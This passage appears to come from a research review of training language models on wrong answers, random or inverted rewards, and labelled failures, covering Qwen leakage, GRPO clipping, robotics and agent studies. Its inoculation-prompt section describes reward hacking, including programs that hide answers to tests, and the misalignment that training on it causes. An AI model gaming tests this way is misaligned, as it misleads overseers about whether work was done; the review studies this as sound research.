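- **Qwen3-8B-Base** learned from PSR to guess answers without working them out. Under NSR it made no steady progress and eventually wrote garbled text.

Domain strength does not seem to be the full explanation, because the distilled model was by far the best of the three at mathematics and penalties alone still damaged it. The training schedule may be part of the reason. Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of sampled answers, compared with four in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so their later updates penalised answers from a noticeably older version of the model. They also found that training on wrong answers widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the training software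 and those computed by the software that generates the answers, and such a gap can make training collapse.

Tang and colleagues argue that wrong answers help a model discover new reasoning. Their evidence is that NSR produced the most short word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training. But garbled text would also score highly on this measure, so a high score is not enough to show new reasoning.

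Giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones produced the best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yu and colleagues warn that keeping the weight on correct answers low for too long can destabilise training, because confident wrong answers may displace correct ones. Their method starts with a low weight and raises it as the model improves.

### Which wrong answers to penalise

The quality of the wrong answers may matter too. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write what they call plausible negative samples, solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. They used reinforcement learning with a partly reversed reward, which was highest for well-formatted solutions that had a wrong answer and reasoning that a reward model and an AI judge rated as convincing.

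Three models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning were then trained further, either with SFT on wrong solutions or with one of several DPO methods. The DPO methods all used the model's own correct solutions as preferred responses, but took the wrong solutions used as dispreferred responses from different sources. The published averages divide the sum of seven test scores by eight, so the table gives recalculated averages.

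| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO, wrong solutions found by sampling | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO, wrong solutions from a model trained with an AI judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| DPO, plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only training with the plausible solutions raised the models' scores above where they started, and the gains of 0.3 to 0.6 points could be chance. Some of the losses from the other methods are larger, so there is stronger evidence that naive wrong answers can harm a well-trained model than that plausible ones help it.

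Di and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes teach a model little because it can tell them apart from correct solutions too easily.

It does matter whether the dispreferred answers are wrong. When Di and colleagues removed that requirement, DPO lowered an untrained Qwen2.5-7B's average on mathematics from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement, DPO raised the average to 34.5. But all the DPO runs also reward correct solutions, so they don't show what plausible mistakes would do in a penalty-only run.

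### Can penalties add an ability?

These results suggest that, over a moderate number of updates, penalising wrong answers preserves a model's existing abilities and makes the model more reliable, but rarely adds new abilities. Reinforcing correct answers can build on a rare success, though the model loses some alternative answers in the process.

The best evidence against this view comes from programming. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, consider tasks with incomplete tests, where a program that fails is certainly wrong but one that passes may be wrong too. Their method, NOPO, never rewards a pass. It applies the NPO loss to the failed programs and multiplies it by the share of programs in the group that passed:

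$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{failed}} \ell_{\text{NPO}}(y_i)$$

Here $G = 16$ is the number of programs sampled for a problem and $c$ is the number that passed. If every program fails, the weight is zero, so training penalises failures only on problems where at least one program passed.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and tested it with more complete checks:

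| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Of 239 problems, the model trained with NOPO solved 40 that the original model had missed in 512 attempts, and it failed only two that the original had solved. Xu and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the model can do.

A model that fails a problem 512 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 512. Raising its success rate to one in 200 would give it a 92% chance of at least one success, even though it could already solve the problem. The model was also trained on the same problems used to test it. Its reasoning mode was switched off, so the original scores understate its ability.

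NOPO's gains carried over to new problems. Training on CodeContests raised the model's pass@16 on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, from 34.4% to 40.6%. The original model reached 42.3% there with 512 attempts per problem, so this gain could also come from making rare successes more common.

A model trained only with penalties would be stronger evidence against the asymmetry if it solved new problems that the original model, with its reasoning mode on, still misses in tens of thousands of attempts. A large gain from penalties alone on puzzles like SynLogic's, which the model almost never solves at the start, would also count against it.

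## Rewarding random or wrong answers as a control

Even penalty-only reinforcement learning depends on correct labels, because a checker must decide which answers to penalise. Researchers can remove the information in these labels by assigning rewards at random, or try to reverse it by rewarding wrong answers. For one popular family of models, both methods raised scores on a standard mathematics test nearly as much as rewarding correct answers did.

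### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. The model wrote 16 answers to each training problem. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH dataset.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the reference answer | 29.1 |
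| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so only the remaining 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain can be credited to correct labels.

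The incorrect reward is a less clean control. Shao and colleagues used only problems on which the majority answer was wrong, so this run trained on different problems from the others. They suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to correct, in which case the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning, as imitating wrong traces does. The model also had to state its answer in a readable form to earn the reward. Some of the labels may have been right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a later experiment in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct, though training on such labels alone still lowered its MATH-500 score by 9.0 points.

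The pattern did not hold for other model families. With random or incorrect rewards, the performance of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly changed little or got worse, while correct rewards still clearly improved the OLMo models.

### Earlier papers without this control

Many earlier papers had tested a new reward mainly on Qwen models and compared the result with the untrained model. In Shao and colleagues' set-up, one such method, which trained on a single problem, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, while rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4. The difference of 4.6 points could be chance, since its standard error is about 2.8 if we treat the two scores as independent.

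Shao and colleagues also tried this method on ten models, along with another that rewards the majority answer to unlabelled test problems. Both methods worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others. These results may somewhat understate how well the methods work, because the team did not tune them for each model. Training on one problem brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8% in their run, compared with 71.2% in the original developers' run.

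On these models, an improvement over the untrained model is not evidence that the information in a reward helped. The earlier rewards may still have been useful, since a majority vote, for example, contains real information whenever the majority is right.

### Prompts and starting scores

The reported gains from random rewards may be so large partly because the reported starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers had significantly underreported them. In quite a few cases, the model scored worse after reinforcement learning than it did before, when the earlier score was measured properly.

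Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt. One worked example in the prompt raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). The same paper found that about 20% of the model's responses ended in repetition, which can prevent it from giving a final answer. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, the model scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with Qwen's default one.

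Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to what it scored without the template.

The first few words of an answer can matter in newer models too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, made Qwen3-4B-Base begin its answers with "Alright", without further training. This recovered 35% of the improvement that reinforcement learning produced on 120 competition problems.

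The model's poor starting format explains why it had so much to gain, but not how random rewards, which favour no format over another, could lead it to a better one.

### Does clipping favour existing habits?

Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the model solved problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

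Answers with code might simply belong to easier problems, so the team also made models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't be the only useful habit, because when the team withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500, although the format reward stopped helping.

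To explain why random rewards would strengthen a habit, Shao and colleagues point to a detail of GRPO. Each answer's weight in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. With coin tosses, the weight is zero on average, so the rewards alone favour no answer.

But GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, and it limits how far they can move a token's probability. Once the probability is more than 20% above or below its value at sampling, clipping cancels any push further away from that value but keeps pushes back towards it.

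These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can only restrict how far it falls. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping restricts both increases and decreases. Over many updates, this could make the model's preferred tokens even more likely.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training without clipping, and random rewards then gave no reliable gain. The test was weak because two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, and results with the third varied so much between seeds that some runs improved a lot.

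Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), with several runs with clipping and several without. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens.

Shao and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is less persuasive than their runs, because random updates partly cancel out while a consistent bias accumulates. Over $n$ independent updates, the noise grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and the bias with $n$, so a bias 17 times smaller than the noise would match it after about $17^2$, or 289, updates. Their runs had 300 steps with eight updates each, or 2,400 updates.

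Chen and colleagues also found that clipping lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, while training without clipping raised it. Accuracy could improve in either case, which is evidence against the idea that the model improves simply by becoming more certain. The unclipped runs also show that a model can improve without clipping, although clipping may well strengthen existing habits. The abstract of *Spurious Rewards* still gives clipping as the explanation in its February 2026 revision.

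### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues proposed that MATH-500 problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced the rest of none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly.

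They then repeated the training on problems that could not have leaked. A program generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, and the team trained on 700 of each length and tested on 300. Since the answers were often long decimals, the reward gave partial credit for a near miss:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true one, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 gets a reward of about 0.9.

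With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model. Inverting the reward, so that better answers received less, made performance collapse.

The leak is real, but this experiment doesn't prove that it caused the whole gain on MATH-500, because pure arithmetic also offers fewer chances to improve by changing strategy or format. Wu and colleagues attribute the small, unsteady gains on five-step problems to format, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison, because its competition problems resemble those in MATH-500 but are newer than the models. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards on AIME 2025, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

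### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how training with such rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B internally. As it trained with incorrect rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the full text, including the problem. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues interpret Qwen's pattern as a shortcut from the problem to a memorised answer.

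They located a trigger for the shortcut in layers 18 to 20. To test it, they treated as leaked any problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Restoring some of the weights in those layers to their original values reduced accuracy on such MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

However, getting a problem right only after training doesn't show that the model had memorised it, because a better format would have the same effect. The researchers chose these MATH-500 problems because the untrained model had failed them, yet it scored 78% on them in the same experiment. Many of the original failures may therefore have been due to chance or the prompt.

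A second test roughly measures how much the shortcut matters. Yan and colleagues trained a detector for signs of leakage and weakened the relevant neurons only when it fired. It fired on 79 of 128 such problems, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Memory retrieval through these neurons seems to account for about 15% of the newly solved problems, though other parts of the network may also hold memorised answers.

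### Are stronger models more likely to improve?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, even though its training data may have included the test. This suggests that test leakage is not enough to produce the gains, but it doesn't rule out leakage as a cause, because the models behind the distilled Llama also show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

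Their theory compares random rewards with correct ones. If $c$ of $G$ answers to a problem are correct, coin tosses reduce the total weight on the correct answers by an average of

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so strong models lose less. But the loss always equals the weight that correct rewards would have given those answers, so the remaining weight is zero on average. The formula can explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

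### Random rewards as a probe

In autumn 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues tested the strength explanation more directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, running each combination of checkpoint and answers 16 times.

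| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical training data, so the gains must depend partly on the model being trained, not only on how many correct answers happened to earn a reward. Memorised answers can't explain the gains because the problems were new, although the later checkpoint may already have been trained on similar problems.

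Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, some runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training can evidently improve how a model approaches a type of task even when the training data contains no valid problems.

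Mao and colleagues propose using random-reward training as a probe of a model's "reachability", meaning how far it can improve from its current state within fixed limits on training. Interpretability researchers usually probe a model by training a small classifier on its activations, but the classifier may learn the task from its own labels. Random rewards avoid this problem. They are independent of the answers, so replacing the correct answer key with any other would leave the training process unchanged. The measurement is

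$$\Delta_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy after training}] - \text{accuracy before training}$$

averaged over runs. It is a lower bound on the improvement that training could achieve without feedback on correctness.

The probe suggests three stages in OLMo-2's development. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly afterwards, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points.

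That last figure depends on four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A model that starts at 13.5% also has much more room to rise than to fall, so large random changes could raise the average by themselves. The paper often highlights the best run at each checkpoint, but picking a run by its test score uses the correct answers, which random rewards leave out. Averaging over many runs is safer, and eight are probably too few with this much variation.

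### Choosing the control runs

The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at a 2026 machine learning conference recommends random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a standard diagnostic control. Some researchers now include such a control. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which puts reward messages in the prompt instead of updating the model, found that real rewards worked better than spurious ones on Qwen2.5-7B. The spurious messages still outperformed the plain baseline, so a comparison with that baseline alone would have overstated the value of the real rewards.

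Random and incorrect rewards are most useful together. Gupta and Joshi explain that the learning signal from a faulty checker is proportional to

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

where $f_+$ is the share of wrong answers it rewards and $f_-$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. A perfect checker has $J = 1$, a coin toss has $J = 0$, and a fully inverted checker has $J = -1$. If only this signal mattered, random rewards would cause no consistent change and inverted rewards would make the model worse. A gain from random rewards therefore reveals an effect of the training procedure, the prompt or the test. If inverted rewards also bring a gain, that effect is strong enough to outweigh a signal in the wrong direction. Rewarding one particular wrong answer, as Shao and colleagues did, is not a full inversion, because every other wrong answer earns nothing.

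Both controls should match the main run, including its starting model and number of updates. Researchers should also test the untrained model with its best prompt and enough tokens to finish its answers, so that the measured gain from training doesn't include fixing problems caused by a poor set-up.

Researchers should repeat the comparison on at least two model families, because a control that gains 21 points on Qwen may gain nothing on Llama. The test should be newer than every model in the comparison. AIME 2025 was new enough for Qwen2.5, but it is so small that one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. A larger set of newly generated problems would measure small differences better, if they require the same kind of reasoning as the original test.

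## Learning from failures that are marked as failures

A random reward gives a model no information about which of its answers were wrong. Researchers can instead provide that information by labeling failed examples as failures and training on them. Roboticists tried this early because failed attempts are often easier to collect than good ones.

### Failed demonstrations in robotics

Plain imitation in robotics works like SFT. The robot learns to reproduce the demonstrator's actions, so it would copy any failures in the data. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extended this method to use failed demonstrations as well as successful ones.

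They describe behaviour by features, such as how often the robot is close to a person or at its target. In simplified form, their method looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_k \big(\mu_k^F(\pi) - \hat\mu_k^F\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_k^S(\pi) = \hat\mu_k^S \ \text{ for every feature } k$$

Here $\hat\mu_k^S$ and $\hat\mu_k^F$ are the average totals of feature $k$ in the successful and failed demonstrations. The same symbols without hats are the policy's averages from the same starting positions. The constraint makes the policy match the successes, and the squared term rewards distance from the failures. The entropy $H$ keeps the policy as random as the constraint allows, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the failures less weight.

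The failures add a weight to each feature's reward:

$$w_k^F = \frac{\mu_k^F(\pi) - \hat\mu_k^F}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the robot spends an average of six steps next to a person in the failures and one step under the current policy. The weight for being next to a person is then $-5/\lambda$, so the robot learns to keep away from people. If the robot reaches the target as often in the failures as under the current policy, the weight for reaching the target is zero. The method can therefore use a run that went wrong in only one respect without discouraging the rest of the robot's behavior in that run.

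The successes take priority over the failures. If both sets of demonstrations had the same starting positions, the constraint would already fix every feature, and the failures would not change the exact solution. The failures help by adding information about situations that the successes don't cover.

In a simulation where a robot had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle, the method learned the desired behaviour better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, even when the failed runs also reached the target. The evidence from real robots is less direct. Shiarlis and colleagues collected 47 good runs with a telepresence robot and 59 failures from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people or followed them. They fitted a reward function to each set, then used the two functions to generate the demonstrations for the comparison and to score the results.

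Failures alone can occasionally be enough to learn a task. *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) represents a task by how much time the robot should spend in each state, and subtracts the time that failed attempts spent there. The researchers used recordings of 24 novices trying to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart. Combining good and bad attempts captured more about the task than the same number of good attempts alone. Bad attempts alone also produced a working, though worse, controller when the researchers subtracted them from a uniform distribution over states. Subtracting failures from a uniform distribution is unlikely to work for language, because almost every possible text that isn't a known failure is gibberish.

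### Ranked demonstrations

A ranking contains more information than a label of success or failure, and it can help a learner surpass all its examples. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trained a reward function $\hat r$ to explain why one demonstration ranks above another. For demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the predicted chance that $\tau_j$ is better is

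$$P(\tau_j \text{ better}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s) - \sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)\Big)$$

where the sums run over the states $s$ in each demonstration. DPO makes the same assumption about preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to earn as much of the learned reward as possible.

The researchers tested this method, T-REX, on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained players. Four of the results were:

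| Game | Best demonstration | Plain imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. We wouldn't expect plain imitation to do better than its examples, but a reward function can extend the trend from bad examples to less bad ones past the best example. Delta learning relies on a similar contrast between weak responses.

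The extrapolation can also go wrong. In Hero, the T-REX player scored zero. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, and the player got its high score by repeating a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

The rankings didn't need to be very accurate. When crowdworkers ranked the demonstrations, 63% to 88% of their labels were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

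### Choosing which failures to use

More recent work suggests that some failures are much more useful than others. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a cube, using 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations. The method learns a short vector for each demonstration, which influences what the model attends to. An extra loss term uses the labels to push apart the attention patterns for successes and failures. When the robot acts, it uses the vector from a successful demonstration with a similar starting image.

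| Training data | Plain imitation (%) | With vectors and labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| 50 successes and 50 failures | 71.6 | 77.8 |
| 50 successes and the 10 failures most like successes | 74.2 | 79.4 |
| 50 successes and the 10 failures least like successes | 70.4 | 71.8 |

Adding all the failures raised the success rate by 0.6 points with plain imitation and by 3.6 points with the new method. Each figure is an average over five seeds, and the 3.6-point gain is a little under two standard errors. The 7.6-point gap between training on the most and least similar failures is about three standard errors, so the choice of failures probably matters. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that near-successes help the model learn the small details that determine whether a lift works.

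### Subtracting a model trained on wrong answers

Near misses are also the most useful failures in a language-model experiment. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones. Both copies used ordinary SFT, so the second is simply a model that imitates dispreferred responses. The combined system, Likra, scores each candidate answer $a$ to a question $q$ by the log of the likelihood ratio:

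$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_+(a \mid q) - \log \pi_-(a \mid q)$$

For a question about which substance is a compound, "table salt" might be the right answer and "salt water" a tempting wrong one. If the first copy gives them log-probabilities of −4 and −3, it would choose "salt water" by itself. If the second copy gives them −5 and −2.5, the scores are +1 and −0.5, so Likra chooses "table salt".

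Hamdan and Yuret tested Likra on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The base model, Mistral-7B, answered 60.0% correctly. SFT on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and Likra reached 81.2% after the second copy had trained on the same number of wrong answers. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one point.

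They conclude that a negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as a positive one. This ratio applies only between roughly 64 and 256 examples, where accuracy rises fastest. Over the full training set, the wrong answers added 14.9 points and the correct ones 6.3, a ratio of about 2.4. Likra worked almost as well when the base model replaced the copy trained on correct answers.

Wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by wrong options from other science questions. Even unrelated sentences from another test raised accuracy to about 70%. These can't teach the model science, so part of the benefit may come from the subtraction itself, which cancels the model's preference for answers that are common phrases regardless of the question.

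Hamdan and Yuret argue that training on a few hundred wrong answers brings out knowledge the base model already had. In support, the second copy made correct answers to new questions less likely, although it had never seen a correct answer during fine-tuning. But that copy might also have learned to recognise the style of wrong options. The run with wrong options from other questions partly controls for style, and its lower accuracy suggests that style isn't the whole explanation on ARC. Style is a greater concern on HellaSwag, a test of everyday text completion, because language models wrote its wrong endings. Likra raised accuracy on that test from 83% to 96%. Training both copies on answers without their questions would show how much style contributes.

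Likra can't easily write text of its own, so Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions. The ratio it uses is in principle the same one that appears in the formula for DPO's optimum, but Likra avoids the difficulties of DPO training because it only has to rank a short list of answers.

### Tagging bad text

A simpler approach for a model that generates text is to tag its training data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call this conditional training. An automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code, and each one gets a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trains on all of the text, good and bad, with the ordinary loss. When it generates text, the prompt starts with the "good" marker.

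The researchers pretrained models of 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and compared conditional training with several alternatives. One alternative used the ordinary loss for good text and the unlikelihood loss for bad text. The researchers tried to prevent toxic language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. To see how markers can do this without any penalty, suppose 5% of sentences are bad, and an insult has a probability of 2% after the "bad" marker and 0.01% after the "good" one. Without markers, its probability would be $0.05 \times 2\% + 0.95 \times 0.01\%$, about 0.11%. Starting with the "good" marker makes the insult about 11 times less likely, while the model can still learn grammar and facts from the bad sentences.

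The results of unlikelihood training depended on the task. It made the model the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic language, but the least resistant to prompts designed to extract personal information. The low-toxicity model was also very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, whereas conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining. On programming problems, unlikelihood training scored lowest, but conditional training also scored lower than ordinary pretraining.

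Tags worked better when the researchers used them from the start of pretraining than when they added them later. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half. Even so, adversarial prompts could elicit bad text from every model, and they were still becoming more effective after ten rounds of attack.

### Failure labels for agents

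The same idea can be applied to failed runs by AI agents, which work on tasks in several steps with tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *NAT*, had GPT-3.5 attempt mathematics problems and factual questions. They added a sentence to each prompt asking for a correct or incorrect solution, depending on whether the attempt had succeeded. After fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat 7B on these runs, they always asked it for a correct solution.

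Their comparison separates the effect of the failed runs from that of the label:

| Training data | Mathematics (%) | HotpotQA (%) | StrategyQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 50.98 | 27.8 | 55.4 |
| Successful and failed runs, no labels | 54.85 | 28.8 | 62.4 |
| Successful and failed runs, with labels | 55.87 | 29.6 | 65.8 |

On mathematics, adding the failed runs without labels accounted for 3.9 of the 4.9 points gained. Those runs still demonstrate the format and tool use, as wrong reasoning traces do. The labels added the other 1.0 point on mathematics and 3.4 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The gains are consistently positive, but repeated experiments would be needed to confirm the smaller ones.

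Labeling failures doesn't always help a model learn from them. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) trained language models on chat sessions in which users teach robots new tasks. Training on both successful and failed sessions worked worse than training on successes alone, and labeling each session as a success or failure made little difference. The researchers speculate that a model doesn't determine at the start whether a session will succeed, so it blends the two kinds of session.

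Penalising an agent's failures can be riskier than labelling them. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), every run with an added penalty did worse than a control that continued SFT for the same 300 steps. On the hardest test, the penalised models scored between 36.6% and 78.6%, compared with 82.6% for the control. The penalty taught the model not to close its tool calls, probably because good and bad calls end the same way. This problem was not visible in the training loss.

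A label in the prompt has much less effect if the model hasn't been trained to use it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models just after one of their tool calls had failed. The probability of repeating the call, measured over a fixed set of candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The text of the call accounted for 83% of this effect, and labeling the call as failed made little difference. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Larger models may have a related weakness. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that failed steps in an agent's history are associated with lower later success, even in advanced closed models, and that removing those steps helps.

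A researcher can also change the task of a failed run so that the run counts as a success. *AgentHER* (2026) writes a new goal for each failed run and keeps the run with its new goal only if the run's records support the goal and two language models judge that the run achieves it. A run in which the agent was asked for the cheapest flight but found the fastest one can then serve as a good example of finding fast flights. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) keeps only the useful steps from a stronger model's failed runs, including its recoveries from mistakes.

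### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompts also change the request. Developers add these instructions during fine-tuning to make bad behaviour seem acceptable, which is meant to limit what the model learns from it, and remove them afterwards. The educational version of the insecure-code dataset works similarly. If the instruction explains the bad reply, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without that instruction.

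Short instructions work well for simple cases of reward hacking, in which a model games the test instead of solving the task. For example, telling the model that it is a malicious assistant can prevent most of the broad misalignment that training on such cases would otherwise cause.

In 2026, a researcher found that simple instructions, such as telling the model that reward hacking was welcome, had little effect on later misalignment when the hacks were more realistic, such as programs that look sound but contain hidden answers to the tests. A long prompt adapted from the one used to generate the data did work, and it included an example. A likely reason is that the short instruction didn't identify the behaviour precisely enough, so the model still learned something general from what the instruction didn't cover. This makes the method less useful against faults that developers can't describe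 in advance. Even a successful inoculation can leave the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

### What the label changes

Suppose half the training answers say that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the other half say Sydney. Without labels, SFT teaches the model to give each answer half the time. If an accurate "good" or "bad" label precedes each answer, the model can learn to say "Canberra" after "good" and "Sydney" after "bad". Both kinds of training reinforce the words "The capital of Australia is", whereas a penalty on the wrong answers would make those words less likely along with "Sydney". If 20% of the labels are wrong, the best the model can learn from these data is to say "Canberra" 80% of the time after the "good" label.

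A label therefore lets the model apply the useful parts of a bad example in every context while limiting the error to prompts with the "bad" label. How well this works depends on whether the model uses the label, which researchers can check by testing it with the "good" label, the "bad" label and no label. If its answers are equally good after both labels, the failed examples may still have helped, but only as ordinary training data. If its answers without a label resemble those after the "bad" label, the error has spread to unlabeled prompts.

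A control run that measures the label's contribution should keep all the examples and assign the labels at random, in the same proportions. The prompts then still contain the label text, but it no longer indicates which responses are failures. Reversing the labels would be a poor negative control, because the model would learn the same distinction with the label names swapped.
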